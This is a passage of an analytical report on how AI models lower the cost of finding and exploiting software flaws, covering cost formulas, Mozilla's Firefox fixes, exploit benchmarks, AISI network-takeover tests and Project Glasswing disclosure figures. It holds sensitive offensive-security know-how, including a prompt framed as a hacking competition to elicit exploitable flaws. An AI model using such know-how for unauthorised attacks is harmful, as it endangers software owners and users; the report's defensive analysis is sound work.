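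Automatic checking works best where a flaw leaves evidence that a machine can detect. Heelan pointed out in a reply to a reader that it doesn't matter if 99 per cent of a model's reports are nonsense, as long as something can filter them out. For memory errors, checking whether the program crashes is often enough. Filtering is harder for errors that cause no crash, such as the misdirected bank statement, because it requires a rule for who may see what. Pesoli and colleagues expect such errors to remain hard to check for automatically, since each depends on the rules of one application.

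The formula was built for defenders, but it also applies to an attacker's discovery costs. An attacker can stop at the first flaw that suits him, whereas the software's maker wants to find them all. In the cheap model's campaign, the attacker would expect to spend $7,550 and the maker $151,000, assuming there are only 20 flaws. An attacker can also test candidate flaws on his own copy of the program and doesn't have to persuade anyone that they are real.

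Some finders leave validation to the people who receive their reports. A firm that sends raw candidates to a volunteer project pays only to generate them, and the volunteers spend evenings and weekends on the rest of the work. Pesoli and colleagues argue that whoever runs the search should also pay to validate the results and prepare patches before reporting them. The AI Cyber Challenge penalised false claims only lightly. A team that got half its submissions wrong on a task lost 6 per cent of its score for that task, much less than a busy maintainer would want.

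### How far the figures can be trusted

Firms that sell AI models or security services produced most of the 2026 figures. They have much more reason to publish a search that found 21 flaws than one that found none. If a firm ran ten similar campaigns at $1,000 each and announced only the successful one, the 21 flaws would have cost about $476 each instead of $48. Nobody outside depthfirst can tell whether it did anything like this. Pesoli and colleagues want firms to publish the number of candidate flaws, the share that maintainers accepted, the cost of failed runs and the hours people spent on validation and engineering.

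Part of the cost of finding a flaw is the engineering work of building the search system, which does not show up on the bill for a single run. This work is easy to leave out because the same system can later search many programs. Microsoft's MDASH, for example, uses more than 100 specialised agents and several models, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft's agentic security system found four critical Windows RCE flaws*.

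Results also depend on how much a researcher tells the model before it starts. In Heelan's tests, o3 found the same known flaw in 8 of 100 runs when he chose the relevant 3,300 lines of code, but in only 1 of 100 when he gave it 12,000. A vendor that shows its system finding a known flaw in a well-chosen part of a program has therefore skipped most of the search. Such demonstrations are useful for comparing models, but they are poor evidence of what an unguided search would cost.

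Nearly all of these searches were on open-source programs, whose code anyone can download. The owner of closed-source software has an advantage because it has the source code, while an outsider has to work from the compiled program or probe a running service. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* reports that MDASH found four critical flaws in Windows and 12 others in the same components, but Microsoft could give it the source code. IBM expects agents to probe services well too, because the work involves reading a response, inferring what happened behind it and choosing the next question. Its examples are imagined attacks, so they don't show how much more a search without the source code would cost.

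Closed code also makes outside checks harder. Microsoft tested MDASH on a private driver with 21 planted flaws, so the results could be checked against a known list, but it designed and ran the test itself. The company has strong reasons to avoid mistakes, and its *Defense at AI speed* (2026) notes that false reports are unusually harmful in components as important as those of Windows.

None of these sources measured what people would have spent to find the same flaws. DARPA compares its $152 with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars, but a bounty pays for a useful report, while a DARPA success might be only an assessment of a report. AI Central says that depthfirst's audit cost about a tenth of what Mythos Preview needed to find a flaw in FFmpeg. This doesn't show that depthfirst's system is ten times more efficient, because the two searches were for different flaws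 and the figures may include different costs.

The evidence shows that a skilled person can now search important open-source code for flaws with a budget of hundreds or thousands of dollars, but not that discovery has become 10 or 100 times cheaper in general. Many criminal groups could also have afforded Anthropic's larger campaign, although they had no authorised access to Mythos Preview. The published cases support a much smaller drop in cost for closed-source software and for people who cannot tell a good report from a bad one.

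### From finding a flaw to building an exploit

Only some confirmed flaws are useful to an attacker. To estimate the cost of an exploitable flaw, Pesoli and colleagues add the cost of assessing a finding to the cost of a confirmed flaw, then divide by the share of findings that turn out to be exploitable. In the invented example, a confirmed flaw costs $1,250 with the more accurate model. If assessing each finding costs another $600 and a quarter are exploitable, an exploitable flaw costs $7,400. The attacker still has to write a working exploit.

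Early in 2026, models were poor at writing browser exploits. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts with Opus 4.6 and got two crude exploits, in a test version of Firefox that lacked some of its protections. Pesoli and colleagues put the cost at about $2,000 per exploit, but the browser's other defences would have stopped both, and a broker would not pay $3 million for an exploit like that.

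Mythos Preview did much better. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) gives Anthropic's results on three sets of tests. The first two start with a flaw that the vendor has already patched, so they measure the cost of building an exploit (*X* in the cost inequality) rather than *D*.

ExploitBench, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd, uses 41 old flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process with 21 of them, which is roughly like taking over one browser tab. No other model did this with the same tools, although one did it for two flaws with a proprietary system. Automatic tests scored the results, and the researchers checked the runs that Anthropic carried out.

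A larger test, ExploitGym, covers 898 old flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source programs. With two hours for each flaw and some security protections switched off, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 (17 per cent), compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview reached the goal through a different flaw from the one it had been given. Academic researchers led the benchmark and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contributed, but Anthropic again ran the tests of its own models.

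The third test combines discovery with exploitation. Anthropic and its partners collected 12 real attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. All 12 came to light after the models' training data ended. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited the contracts in all 12 cases and took the equivalent of $35 million, about 75 per cent more than the next-best model. Smart contracts are unusually favourable targets because the money sits inside the program, so the result is weak evidence of how an attacker would profit from a flaw in a video player.

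Exploits for sale also have to be reliable, since a buyer may get only one attempt. In one V8 case, Mythos Preview built an exploit that worked almost every time, while publicly known exploits depended on chance. Two experts, one of whom helped create the benchmark, had privately discussed the same approach and dismissed it as too complex. This is a single example, but it concerns the part of the work that kept exploits expensive after fuzzing.

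Cheaper exploits can make a hardened target profitable to attack. In the invented example from the start of this report, an exploit for the hardened target cost $60,000, more than the $50,000 the attack could bring in. If discovery costs $1,000 and the other costs come to $10,000, the attack becomes profitable once an exploit costs less than $39,000. If models cut the exploit's cost to $10,000, the attacker would gain $29,000. Hardening would protect the owner only if it still made exploits expensive for someone with a good model. ExploitGym's main results don't show whether it does, because they come from targets with protections switched off. But ExploitBench includes V8's own sandbox, and Mythos Preview got through it in more than half of the cases.

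Breaking into an organisation takes more than an exploit. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the later stages of an attack independently of Anthropic. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts and got through an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

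It failed to complete a second simulation, of a network with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office systems before reaching that equipment. Its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

The simulated networks had no defenders watching them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. The results suggest that models can reduce *O*, the cost of running an attack, but AISI did not measure *p*, the attacker's chance of being caught. A model that moves quickly and sets off many alarms might raise *p*.

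## Three answers to whether the balance has broken, spring 2026

In the spring of 2026, three experienced practitioners looked at results like these and agreed that models had become very good at finding flaws, but disagreed about what would happen next. Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer for Firefox, thought defenders could now win. Thomas Ptacek, who had spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws for a living, expected attackers to break into the many ordinary systems that experts had never bothered with. Justin Elze, writing for the security firm TrustedSec, thought most organisations had the same problem as before and less time to deal with it.

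### Holley's case for the defenders

Holley made his argument in April in *The zero-days are numbered*, on Mozilla's blog. He describes the earlier state of affairs as a draw. Vendors took security seriously, but everyone quietly accepted that bringing exploits to zero was unrealistic, because the attack surface was too large to defend completely with the tools they had. He thinks this has changed, for these reasons:

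1. Attackers had an advantage because they could spend months of expert work on a single flaw that machines missed.
2. Mozilla has found no kind of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't, so this advantage is disappearing.
3. Mozilla has also seen no flaw from a model that an elite researcher could not have found. Firefox is built in modules that people can reason about, so Holley does not expect future models to uncover kinds of flaw that nobody can understand.
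4. The number of flaws is finite.

He concludes that defenders can eventually find them all.

The evidence came from two rounds of searching. In the first, Anthropic's researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages, and then in the rest of the browser. They sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Of these, 22 were security flaws, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* explains that each report came with a small test that reproduced the problem, so engineers began fixing the first flaws within hours. Some of the minor findings were the kind fuzzers also catch, but others were logic errors that fuzzers had missed.

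Mozilla then built its own search system on top of its fuzzing machines and later ran it with Mythos Preview, finding the 271 flaws it fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March 2026. The in-house figures marked "about" come from Mozilla's statement that the remaining 111 divided roughly into thirds.

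| How Mozilla learned of the flaws it fixed in April | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other models in the same system | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other in-house methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |

Models run on Mozilla's behalf therefore accounted for roughly four-fifths of the fixes. Outsiders alone reported more flaws than Mozilla used to fix in a month, and some of them probably used models too.

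Mozilla had tried using GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to review its code, but they raised too many false alarms. The new system lets the model test possible bugs. Its prompt states that a certain file contains a bug and instructs the model to find it and build a test case. Many copies do this at once on separate virtual machines. If the test crashes a special build of Firefox that detects memory errors, Mozilla treats that as strong evidence of a real bug. Techzine reports that a second model then checks the first one's results. People still had to remove duplicates, write and review patches, and manage the releases, and more than 100 people contributed code.

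The model found some very old flaws this way. One had been present for 20 years in the code that transforms XML documents. Another appeared when a web page added more than 65,535 rows to a table in a particular way, which overflowed a counter. Fuzzers had failed for years to trigger that overflow.

The news report *Mozilla: Anthropic's Mythos found 271 zero-day vulnerabilities in Firefox 150* pointed out that Holley's announcement didn't give the severity of the 271 flaws. Mozilla later rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw, but it doesn't establish that the flaw alone would let an attacker take over someone's computer. Mozilla assigns the rating from the type of crash and usually doesn't try to build an exploit. Many of the flaws were also of little use alone. When the model looked for sandbox escapes, it was allowed to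 assume that an attacker had already taken over the sandboxed process, and it could even rewrite the code running there.

The release notes also caused some confusion because they credited Claude with only three flaws, all from Anthropic's earlier reports. Mozilla had grouped the flaws it found itself, including the 271, under three other entries covering 316 bugs.

Holley's second premise is the hardest to check. Mozilla compares the model with the researchers whose reports it has studied for years, but the company never sees the flaws that spy agencies and exploit makers keep to themselves. Ptacek consulted a researcher he calls the smartest he knows, who doubted that models could reproduce unwritten techniques. If a few people can still find flaws that models miss, well-funded attackers will hire them, and Mozilla's scans won't stop those attackers.

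### Later releases of Firefox

If Firefox were running out of flaws, repeated searches of equal effort should find fewer each time. The rise from 22 to 271 is no evidence against this, because Mozilla had a better model and searched more widely the second time. In May, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs.

Mozilla was still fixing many Firefox flaws in the autumn. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them rated high, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*. That is fewer than in Firefox 150, but Mozilla had moved to faster releases in September, so the previous version was only two weeks old. At 167 fixes every two weeks, the monthly total would be about 360, not far below April's 423.

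One release can't establish a monthly rate, and the published counts are hard to compare. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla now publishes a separate entry for each memory flaw it finds itself, where it used to group them, so the increase in entries is partly due to bookkeeping. Nobody has published how much searching went into each release, so a fall in the count could mean that Mozilla searched less.

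The credits in Firefox 159 are more informative. OpenAI reported 41 of the flaws, all rated high, and 34 of those were credited to its Codex Security agent, which had no credits in the previous release. By then, Mozilla had been searching with models for about eight months. Some of the 41 flaws may have been in new code, but Mozilla's searches had missed any older ones. Either way, defenders had not found everything by October. More encouragingly for Mozilla, its own team found 12 of the 13 flaws that allowed an escape from the sandbox, while OpenAI found none.

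### How much finiteness helps

A finite number of flaws helps defenders only if they can find and repair them in a reasonable time. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out how long that takes. They study AI systems, where an attack may be a prompt or a whole conversation, so their results apply to ordinary software only by analogy. But the reasoning about finding and repairing items on a list is the same.

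Suppose that there are *N* flaws and that defenders search in rounds. In each round they have at least a chance ε of finding any given flaw that remains. They repair whatever they find before the next round, and no later change undoes a repair. To have at most a chance δ of having missed something, it is enough to search for

*t = ln(N/δ) / ε*

rounds. With 1,000 flaws and a 1 per cent chance of finding each one per round, defenders need about 1,150 rounds to be 99 per cent sure of having found everything. With a million flaws they need about 1,840, only 60 per cent more. But if the hardest flaw is ten times as hard to find, the search takes ten times as long. Holley's claim that defects are finite therefore tells us less than how easily a model can find the most obscure one. For Ross Anderson's imaginary defender Brian, who had a 1 per cent chance a year of finding any of a million bugs,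 the formula gives about 1,800 years. If searching became 1,000 times faster, it would give less than two.

But Firefox keeps changing, so new flaws join the list. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the list grows without limit, defenders can eventually find each flaw, yet at every moment there may be at least one they haven't found yet. A persistent attacker needs only the flaws that exist today.

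In that case, the number of remaining flaws depends on how fast developers add them and what share defenders find. In an invented example, if developers add 10 flaws a month and defenders find 5 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, the number settles at 10/0.05, or 200. If a model raises the share they find to 50 per cent, the number falls to 20. But if developers also use models to write ten times as much code of the same quality, it goes back to 200.

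Holley warns in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that the difficulty of finding its bugs could then grow at least as fast as the tools improve. He wants developers to keep critical software understandable. His third premise therefore depends partly on policy, because Firefox's modular design will help defenders only as long as Mozilla maintains it.

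In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier conditionally agreed with Holley, writing that the technology favours defenders if they can patch the flaws and get the patches to users quickly. Firefox is a favourable case because most copies update themselves. But one reader replied that the post had made him realise he had not installed a two-week-old Firefox patch on his phone.

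Schneier had discussed harder cases earlier that month in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, on Schneier on Security. He expects new software to favour the defender, since developers can search it for flaws before release. Older software is harder to protect, because many internet-connected cameras, refrigerators and factory controllers have no security team maintaining them, and some can't be patched. He also doubts that models will repair flaws as easily as they find them, because a repair needs more testing and a broader understanding of the system. Large organisations delay updates because a bad one could break something they depend on.

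Even where repair goes well, Schneier expects the remaining flaws to become more valuable. Models will remove the obvious ones first, and attackers will look for subtle ones that only they know about, as intelligence agencies already do. A much safer Firefox might still have a few such flaws.

### Ptacek's case for the attackers

Ptacek published *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* on 30 March, shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition* (2026) credits the essay to Thomas and Erin Ptacek, although it is written in the first person singular. Schneier and two colleagues had expressed a similar fear the previous October in Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. They thought attackers already had the advantage and AI threatened to "tip the scales completely", though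 they also described how AI could help defenders. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* gives a more specific reason to worry, based on how experts used to spend their time.

Ptacek argues that ordinary systems were protected partly by good engineering and partly by a shortage of experts. To exploit a browser, a specialist might have to learn how a particular font library arranges its data in memory, which is tedious and useless for anything else. Specialists did it because a browser exploit was worth a lot of money. They had no reason to make the same effort for a printer or a hospital's database, so much of that software has never been fuzzed, let alone examined by an expert.

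A criminal who broke into a hospital through an old router could collect a ransom, but a specialist could earn more from a reliable Chrome exploit, so the best specialists left routers alone. Owners came to rely on this without deciding to, and Ptacek says that every IT department in North America built it into its estimate of risk. In the cost inequality, a router was secure enough because *D* and *X* included the time of specialists who could earn more elsewhere.

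Models remove that shortage. Ptacek describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, looks for flaws with a very short script. For every source file in a program, the script sends the model a prompt in which Carlini says he is in a hacking competition and asks for an exploitable flaw, starting from that file. Starting from different files makes the model take different paths through the code. The script then gives each report back to the model to confirm that the flaw is real. According to Ptacek, almost every flaw that passes this second check is real. In the publishing system Ghost, the script found a flaw that let outsiders send commands to the database.

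If searching is this easy, attackers can try everything instead of choosing targets carefully, and that includes devices that somebody has to visit in person to repair. Ptacek isn't very worried about Chrome, iPhones or Android phones, because their makers have large budgets and expert staff, and the products update automatically. Holley's evidence comes from this kind of product, so the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

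Some of Ptacek's argument was a forecast, and Carlini's success rate is second-hand. The Reformed Analyst's *vulnerability research isnt cooked* objects that the argument is incomplete, given what AI can do now and how security practitioners work. Ptacek also dismisses closed source code as a defence, arguing that models can read a program's compiled instructions directly. Schneier thought this would probably be true soon, but he listed it among the things nobody knew yet.

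### Does another layer still help?

A friend of Ptacek's at a large vendor raised the more serious objection that sandboxes and other layers will keep exploits difficult to build even when models make flaws easy to find. Ptacek answers that to a model, four layers are "an iterated version of the same problem". Each layer is software that can also be searched for flaws.

Whether that makes layers useless depends on how the attacker works through them. Suppose he gets through each of four layers on one try in ten. If he can practise on each layer separately and keep what works, he needs about 40 tries in all, but if every failure sends him back to the beginning, he needs about 10,000. Building an exploit on his own computer is close to the first case, which supports Ptacek's argument. If he is inside a company's network, he is closer to the second, because a failed attempt may set off an alarm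 and get him thrown out.

Firefox's records also show that some defences work well against a model. Security researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by altering prototypes, the templates that JavaScript objects inherit from. Mozilla then froze the prototypes in the privileged part of the browser, which removed this whole type of attack at once instead of fixing each case. When engineers later read the logs of their searches, they saw the model try to escape this way many times and fail.

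Majumdar and Chavan's model shows how much searching such repairs can save. Suppose 1,000 flaws belong to 10 families of 100, and each round of searching turns up one of the 1,000, all equally likely. Defenders need about 7,500 rounds on average to fix them all if each repair fixes a single flaw, but only about 29 if each repair fixes a whole family.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, offers a model of how layers and routes combine. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) treats an attack route as a series of layers that the attacker has to get past one after another. If he gets past each layer with probability *b*, and there are *L* layers on each of *M* independent routes, his chance of success is

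*1 − (1 − b^L)^M*

The first row of this table is the Alliance's example. The other rows apply the formula to invented changes.

| Chance of getting past one layer | Layers | Routes | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 20% | 3 | 100 | 55% |
| 20% | 4 | 100 | 15% |
| 20% | 5 | 100 | 3% |
| 20% | 3 | 20 | 15% |

If AI doubles an attacker's chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through a three-layer route rises eightfold, which supports Ptacek's view. But adding a fourth layer reverses most of that increase, and adding a fifth brings the chance below where it started. Closing four-fifths of the routes helps as much as adding the fourth layer.

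The Alliance describes the model as a way to understand relationships and says the model's figures are not measurements. It also admits that real routes are not independent, since one stolen password may open several. This dependence can also help the defender, because requiring a second proof of identity at login protects many routes at once.

The Alliance's pessimism comes mostly from its view of organisations. They add systems faster than security staff, so each system gets less attention, and attackers may reach an important system through a neglected one. Defenders also can't switch off an old application just because it is dangerous, since the business may need it for years. A tool that finds more flaws therefore gives defenders more to fix but no more time to fix it. The Alliance advises them to strengthen the boundaries between systems and not to rely on patching faster than attackers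 can build exploits. It thinks the balance favours attackers for now but could later shift to defenders who follow this advice. This conclusion is more moderate than Ptacek's, although both are based on repairs being slow.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

The Alliance's formula treats each layer's strength as fixed. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, lets the attacker use AI to weaken the defence as well as to attack harder. With the defender's investment written as *I*, the chance of a breach in his model is

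*q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δI)]*

Here *q₀* is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI. As the attacker invests in AI, the factor *h* grows and δ, which measures how much each unit of the defender's investment helps, shrinks. For instance, if the defender buys an intrusion detection system, the attacker uses AI to avoid detection.

Suppose, with invented figures, that *q₀* is 10 per cent, *h* starts at 1 and *δI* at 4. The chance of a breach is then 2.2 per cent. If the attacker's AI doubles *h*, the chance rises to 4.3 per cent. If the AI also halves *δ*, the chance rises to 6.9 per cent. After both changes, the defender would have to invest 4.5 times as much to get back to 2.2 per cent.

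Bono considers whether a defender could avoid this by attacking her own systems first, as Mozilla did, and concludes that it would help but wouldn't remove the attacker's advantage. An attacker can change his methods immediately, but a defender has to turn each discovery into a change that doesn't interrupt the business or break other software. In Bono's model, the contest still settles at a stable level under fairly general conditions, so the balance gets worse for the defender but doesn't collapse.

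Having more systems to protect need not put the defender at a disadvantage if signs of an attack on one help her detect attacks on all the others. If she can learn nothing about the others from any one system, her investment is spread over more and more systems until it barely protects any of them. Some patterns are visible only when many organisations combine their data. Bono argues, without deriving it from the model, that firms will spend too little on such sharing and too much on private defences that mainly send attackers to somebody else. All of this depends on functions he assumed, and nobody has measured how quickly δ falls in practice.

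### Elze's case that attackers have cheaper ways in

Ptacek's argument holds only if attackers want new flaws in routers and printers. Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, replies that most attackers already get in without new flaws. They buy stolen passwords, trick employees with phishing emails, or use known flaws that the owner never patched. Once inside, they move around easily because the network has few internal barriers.

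He therefore rejects the total number of flaws as a measure of danger. Many flaws can't be reached from outside, and others are too hard to turn into an attack. The flaws that matter lie on a route an attacker can use and is willing to pay for. This applies the cost inequality to each route separately.

The Cloud Security Alliance's own example, which compares two ways to steal a company's data from Amazon's cloud, supports him. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the database has to get past three strong layers and succeeds about once in a billion attempts. An attacker who phishes a developer and takes the passwords saved in their browser succeeds about once in 2,200. The Alliance calls the first figure very optimistic, but even if AI made the database attack 1,000 times more likely to succeed, phishing would still be hundreds of times more likely to work.

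However, past attackers chose stolen passwords when new flaws were expensive, so their choices are weak evidence of what attackers will do when flaws are cheap. Suppose it costs $3,000 to get into each company with a stolen password. A new flaw in a common router costs $100,000 to find and $20,000 to exploit, but works against every company that uses the router. The flaw becomes cheaper after 40 victims. If the cost of finding it falls to $1,000, it becomes cheaper after seven. With these invented figures, a small gang would keep buying passwords and a large one would switch, unless owners patched their routers before the gang reached its seventh victim.

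Flaws that are easy to find also help an attacker who logged in with a password. He may have an ordinary employee's account and want control of the whole machine, which the Linux flaw Copy Fail provided. Elze accepts this and expects attackers to move faster from a first foothold to wider control. He also comes close to Ptacek's view in conceding that the industry has relied on attackers' inefficiency more than it likes to admit, and that this protection is weakening. Attackers can study a published fix to see what it repaired, so owners who haven't installed it are in more danger than before.

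He is calmer because of what happened to earlier threats. In the 1990s, Unix machines came with many network services switched on, often running with full control of the system. Later, criminals could cheaply rent Blackhole, a kit that attacked browsers automatically. Each seemed to have changed everything, but became less profitable when vendors changed the underlying technology. Operating systems turned on firewalls by default, and browsers dropped the plug-ins that such kits attacked.

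The big American retailers learned the same lesson at greater cost. Intruders stole card details from the memory of shop tills at Target, Home Depot and others. These thefts declined when chip cards made stolen details harder to use and encryption kept readable card numbers out of the tills. Better monitoring had not ended them. Elze expects the problem of cheap flaw discovery to end in a similar way, with safer programming languages, better code-checking tools and fewer unnecessary connections between systems.

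But these changes took years, and by then the retailers' customers had already lost their data. So Elze's history makes it likely that engineers can restore the balance, but it doesn't show that an owner is secure enough in the meantime. To know that, an owner needs some way to tell whether the new costs still deter attackers.

### When equal progress changes nothing

Majumdar and Chavan offer such a condition. In their model, an attacker and a defender race to find the same flaw. The defender first decides how much to invest, and the attacker sees this and chooses his effort, *a*. He finds the flaw at rate *ra*, where *r* is how productive his searching is, and the defender finds it at rate *m*. The attacker therefore wins the race with probability

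*ra / (ra + m)*

If he wins, he earns *v* for each unit of time until the defender detects and ends the compromise, which she does at rate μ. This takes 1/μ on average. Each unit of effort costs him *c*, so his expected profit is

*(v/μ) · ra/(ra + m) − ca*

More effort improves his odds, but each extra unit helps less than the last. If even the first unit costs more than it brings in, he doesn't search at all. That happens when

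*mμ ≥ vr/c*

Otherwise he searches, and the chance of a compromise is

*P = 1 − √(mμc / vr)*

The rate μ measures how fast the defender responds after a break-in, not how many users install a patch. If she responds quickly, the attacker gains little from winning the race, so she can deter him without being especially good at finding flaws.

If a new model makes searching 100 times as productive for both sides, *m* and *r* both grow by a factor of 100. That factor cancels inside the square root, so *P* stays the same. This follows from the formula, although Majumdar and Chavan don't discuss it. The next table starts from their illustrative values, in which *v* is 4 and everything else is 1.

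| Change from the starting point | Chance of compromise |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Both sides search 100 times as well | 50% |
| Attacker searches 100 times as well, defender 25 times | 75% |
| Both search 100 times as well, defender responds twice as fast | 29% |
| Both search 100 times as well, defender responds four times as fast | 0% |

If both sides have the same tools, the outcome depends on how fast the defender responds and how much the attacker can earn. A model that also makes break-ins more profitable raises *v* and hurts the defender. The defender also suffers if attackers can use their discoveries at once while owners wait for somebody to approve a patch, because the defender's *m* covers both finding a flaw and making it harmless.

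Deterrence may also cost more than it is worth. In the simulations, the defender often did best by investing in discovery, response or both while leaving some attacks profitable. When attacks were cheapest, she did best to spend only on faster response. Her expected time under compromise was then 62 per cent lower, and her total costs 38 per cent lower, than those of a defender who could invest only in discovery. The figures are illustrative, and the model assumes a single attacker who knows exactly how well defended his target is.

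This result differs from the earlier example of Paddy and Brian, in which cheaper discovery first helped the attacker and then, with complete repair, helped the defender, because the two calculations measure different things. Majumdar and Chavan calculate each side's odds of winning the race for one flaw, and those odds stay the same when both sides speed up equally. The earlier example starts with a fixed stock of flaws and counts how many the attacker holds at the end of a year.

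The same odds apply there. Brian searches 10,000 times as much as Paddy, so out of a million flaws Paddy finds about 100 first, however fast they both work. At the original speed, Paddy finds about one of these a year, and Brian takes another century on average to find it. When both search 1,000 times faster, Paddy finds almost all of them within the first year, but Brian finds each one about five weeks later.

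If the stock of flaws is fixed, cheaper discovery means that centuries of attacks happen in one bad year and very few happen afterwards, which is roughly what Holley expects for Firefox. But new code adds new flaws. If developers added 10,000 a year, Paddy would still find about one of them before Brian each year, and the harm he did would depend on how quickly Brian found it too and got the fix to the British Army's computers.

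## What repair and attack figures have shown since May 2026

If cheap discovery mostly brings attacks forward in time, the damage depends on how quickly people write and install repairs. By November 2026 there were enough figures to test what Holley, Ptacek and Elze had argued in the spring. None of them made a numerical forecast, so this table gives what their arguments imply:

| Measure | Holley | Ptacek | Elze |
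|---|---|---|---|
| Repair rate | Keeps up with discovery, at least where vendors search their own code | Falls far behind outside the big vendors | Stays low, because owners were always slow to patch |
| Zero-day attacks | Fall once vendors have found most flaws | Rise, especially against neglected products | Rise little, because attackers have cheaper ways in |
| Time from disclosure to attack | Matters little where updates are automatic | Shrinks | Shrinks |
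| Rediscovery | High, so repairs take flaws away from attackers | High, so attackers soon have what researchers have | Matters little |

Faster attacks would be consistent with both Ptacek's and Elze's views. The number of zero-day attacks distinguishes those views better, because only Ptacek expects attackers to want many new flaws.

### Project Glasswing's reports and repairs

The largest public record of repairs comes from Project Glasswing. About 50 partners searched their own software for flaws with Mythos Preview, while Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports results for the open-source scans up to 22 May, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the disclosure totals for all severities.

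| Stage by 22 May | All severities | Rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Candidates that people had assessed | Not given | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | Not given | 1,587 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Patched | 97 | 75 |

Maintainers had patched about 6 per cent of all the flaws disclosed to them and 14 per cent of the serious ones. Many reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days. It had also sent 1,129 reports without checking them first, because some maintainers had asked for that. If the 1,596 disclosures include these, as they seem to, no human had checked seven in ten of them before they were sent, and some will never need a patch.

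Anthropic adds that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. But an average over finished patches leaves out flaws that maintainers are still fixing, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of findings. The September figures below come from his *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). "Reported" includes flaws that maintainers have since fixed.

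| | 22 May | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,298 | 5,083 |
| Recorded as fixed | 97 | 202 | 217 |
| Fixed, as a share of reported | 6% | 9% | 4% |

The number of recorded fixes is almost certainly too low. In September Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while its ledger showed 202, and the higher number would put the share patched at about 18 per cent. By November Garrity had attributed 442 CVEs to Anthropic. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, and some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so maintainers probably fixed more than the 15 flaws recorded in the eight weeks before November.

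The ledger listed 7,349 findings in November, and 5,276 remain after subtracting 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals. (VulnCheck's table lists 1,670 duplicates, but only 1,654 fits the other totals.) Infosecurity Magazine describes the 5,276 as validated, but also reports that Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified reports by October. Many of the 5,276 are therefore probably still unverified. By October, Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand.

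These totals are all far below the 129,000 verified flaws that Bloomberg Opinion credited to Glasswing for April to July. Anthropic's open-source scans had produced only 26,153 candidates by September, so more than 100,000 of the verified flaws would have to come from partners searching their own software. That is possible. Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs in the first month, and Anthropic later gave 150 more organisations access. If 200 organisations averaged 650 flaws each, they would reach the total. But outsiders can't check the partners' findings or see how many flaws they have repaired. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, suspected that something was wrong with the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

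### What maintainers receive

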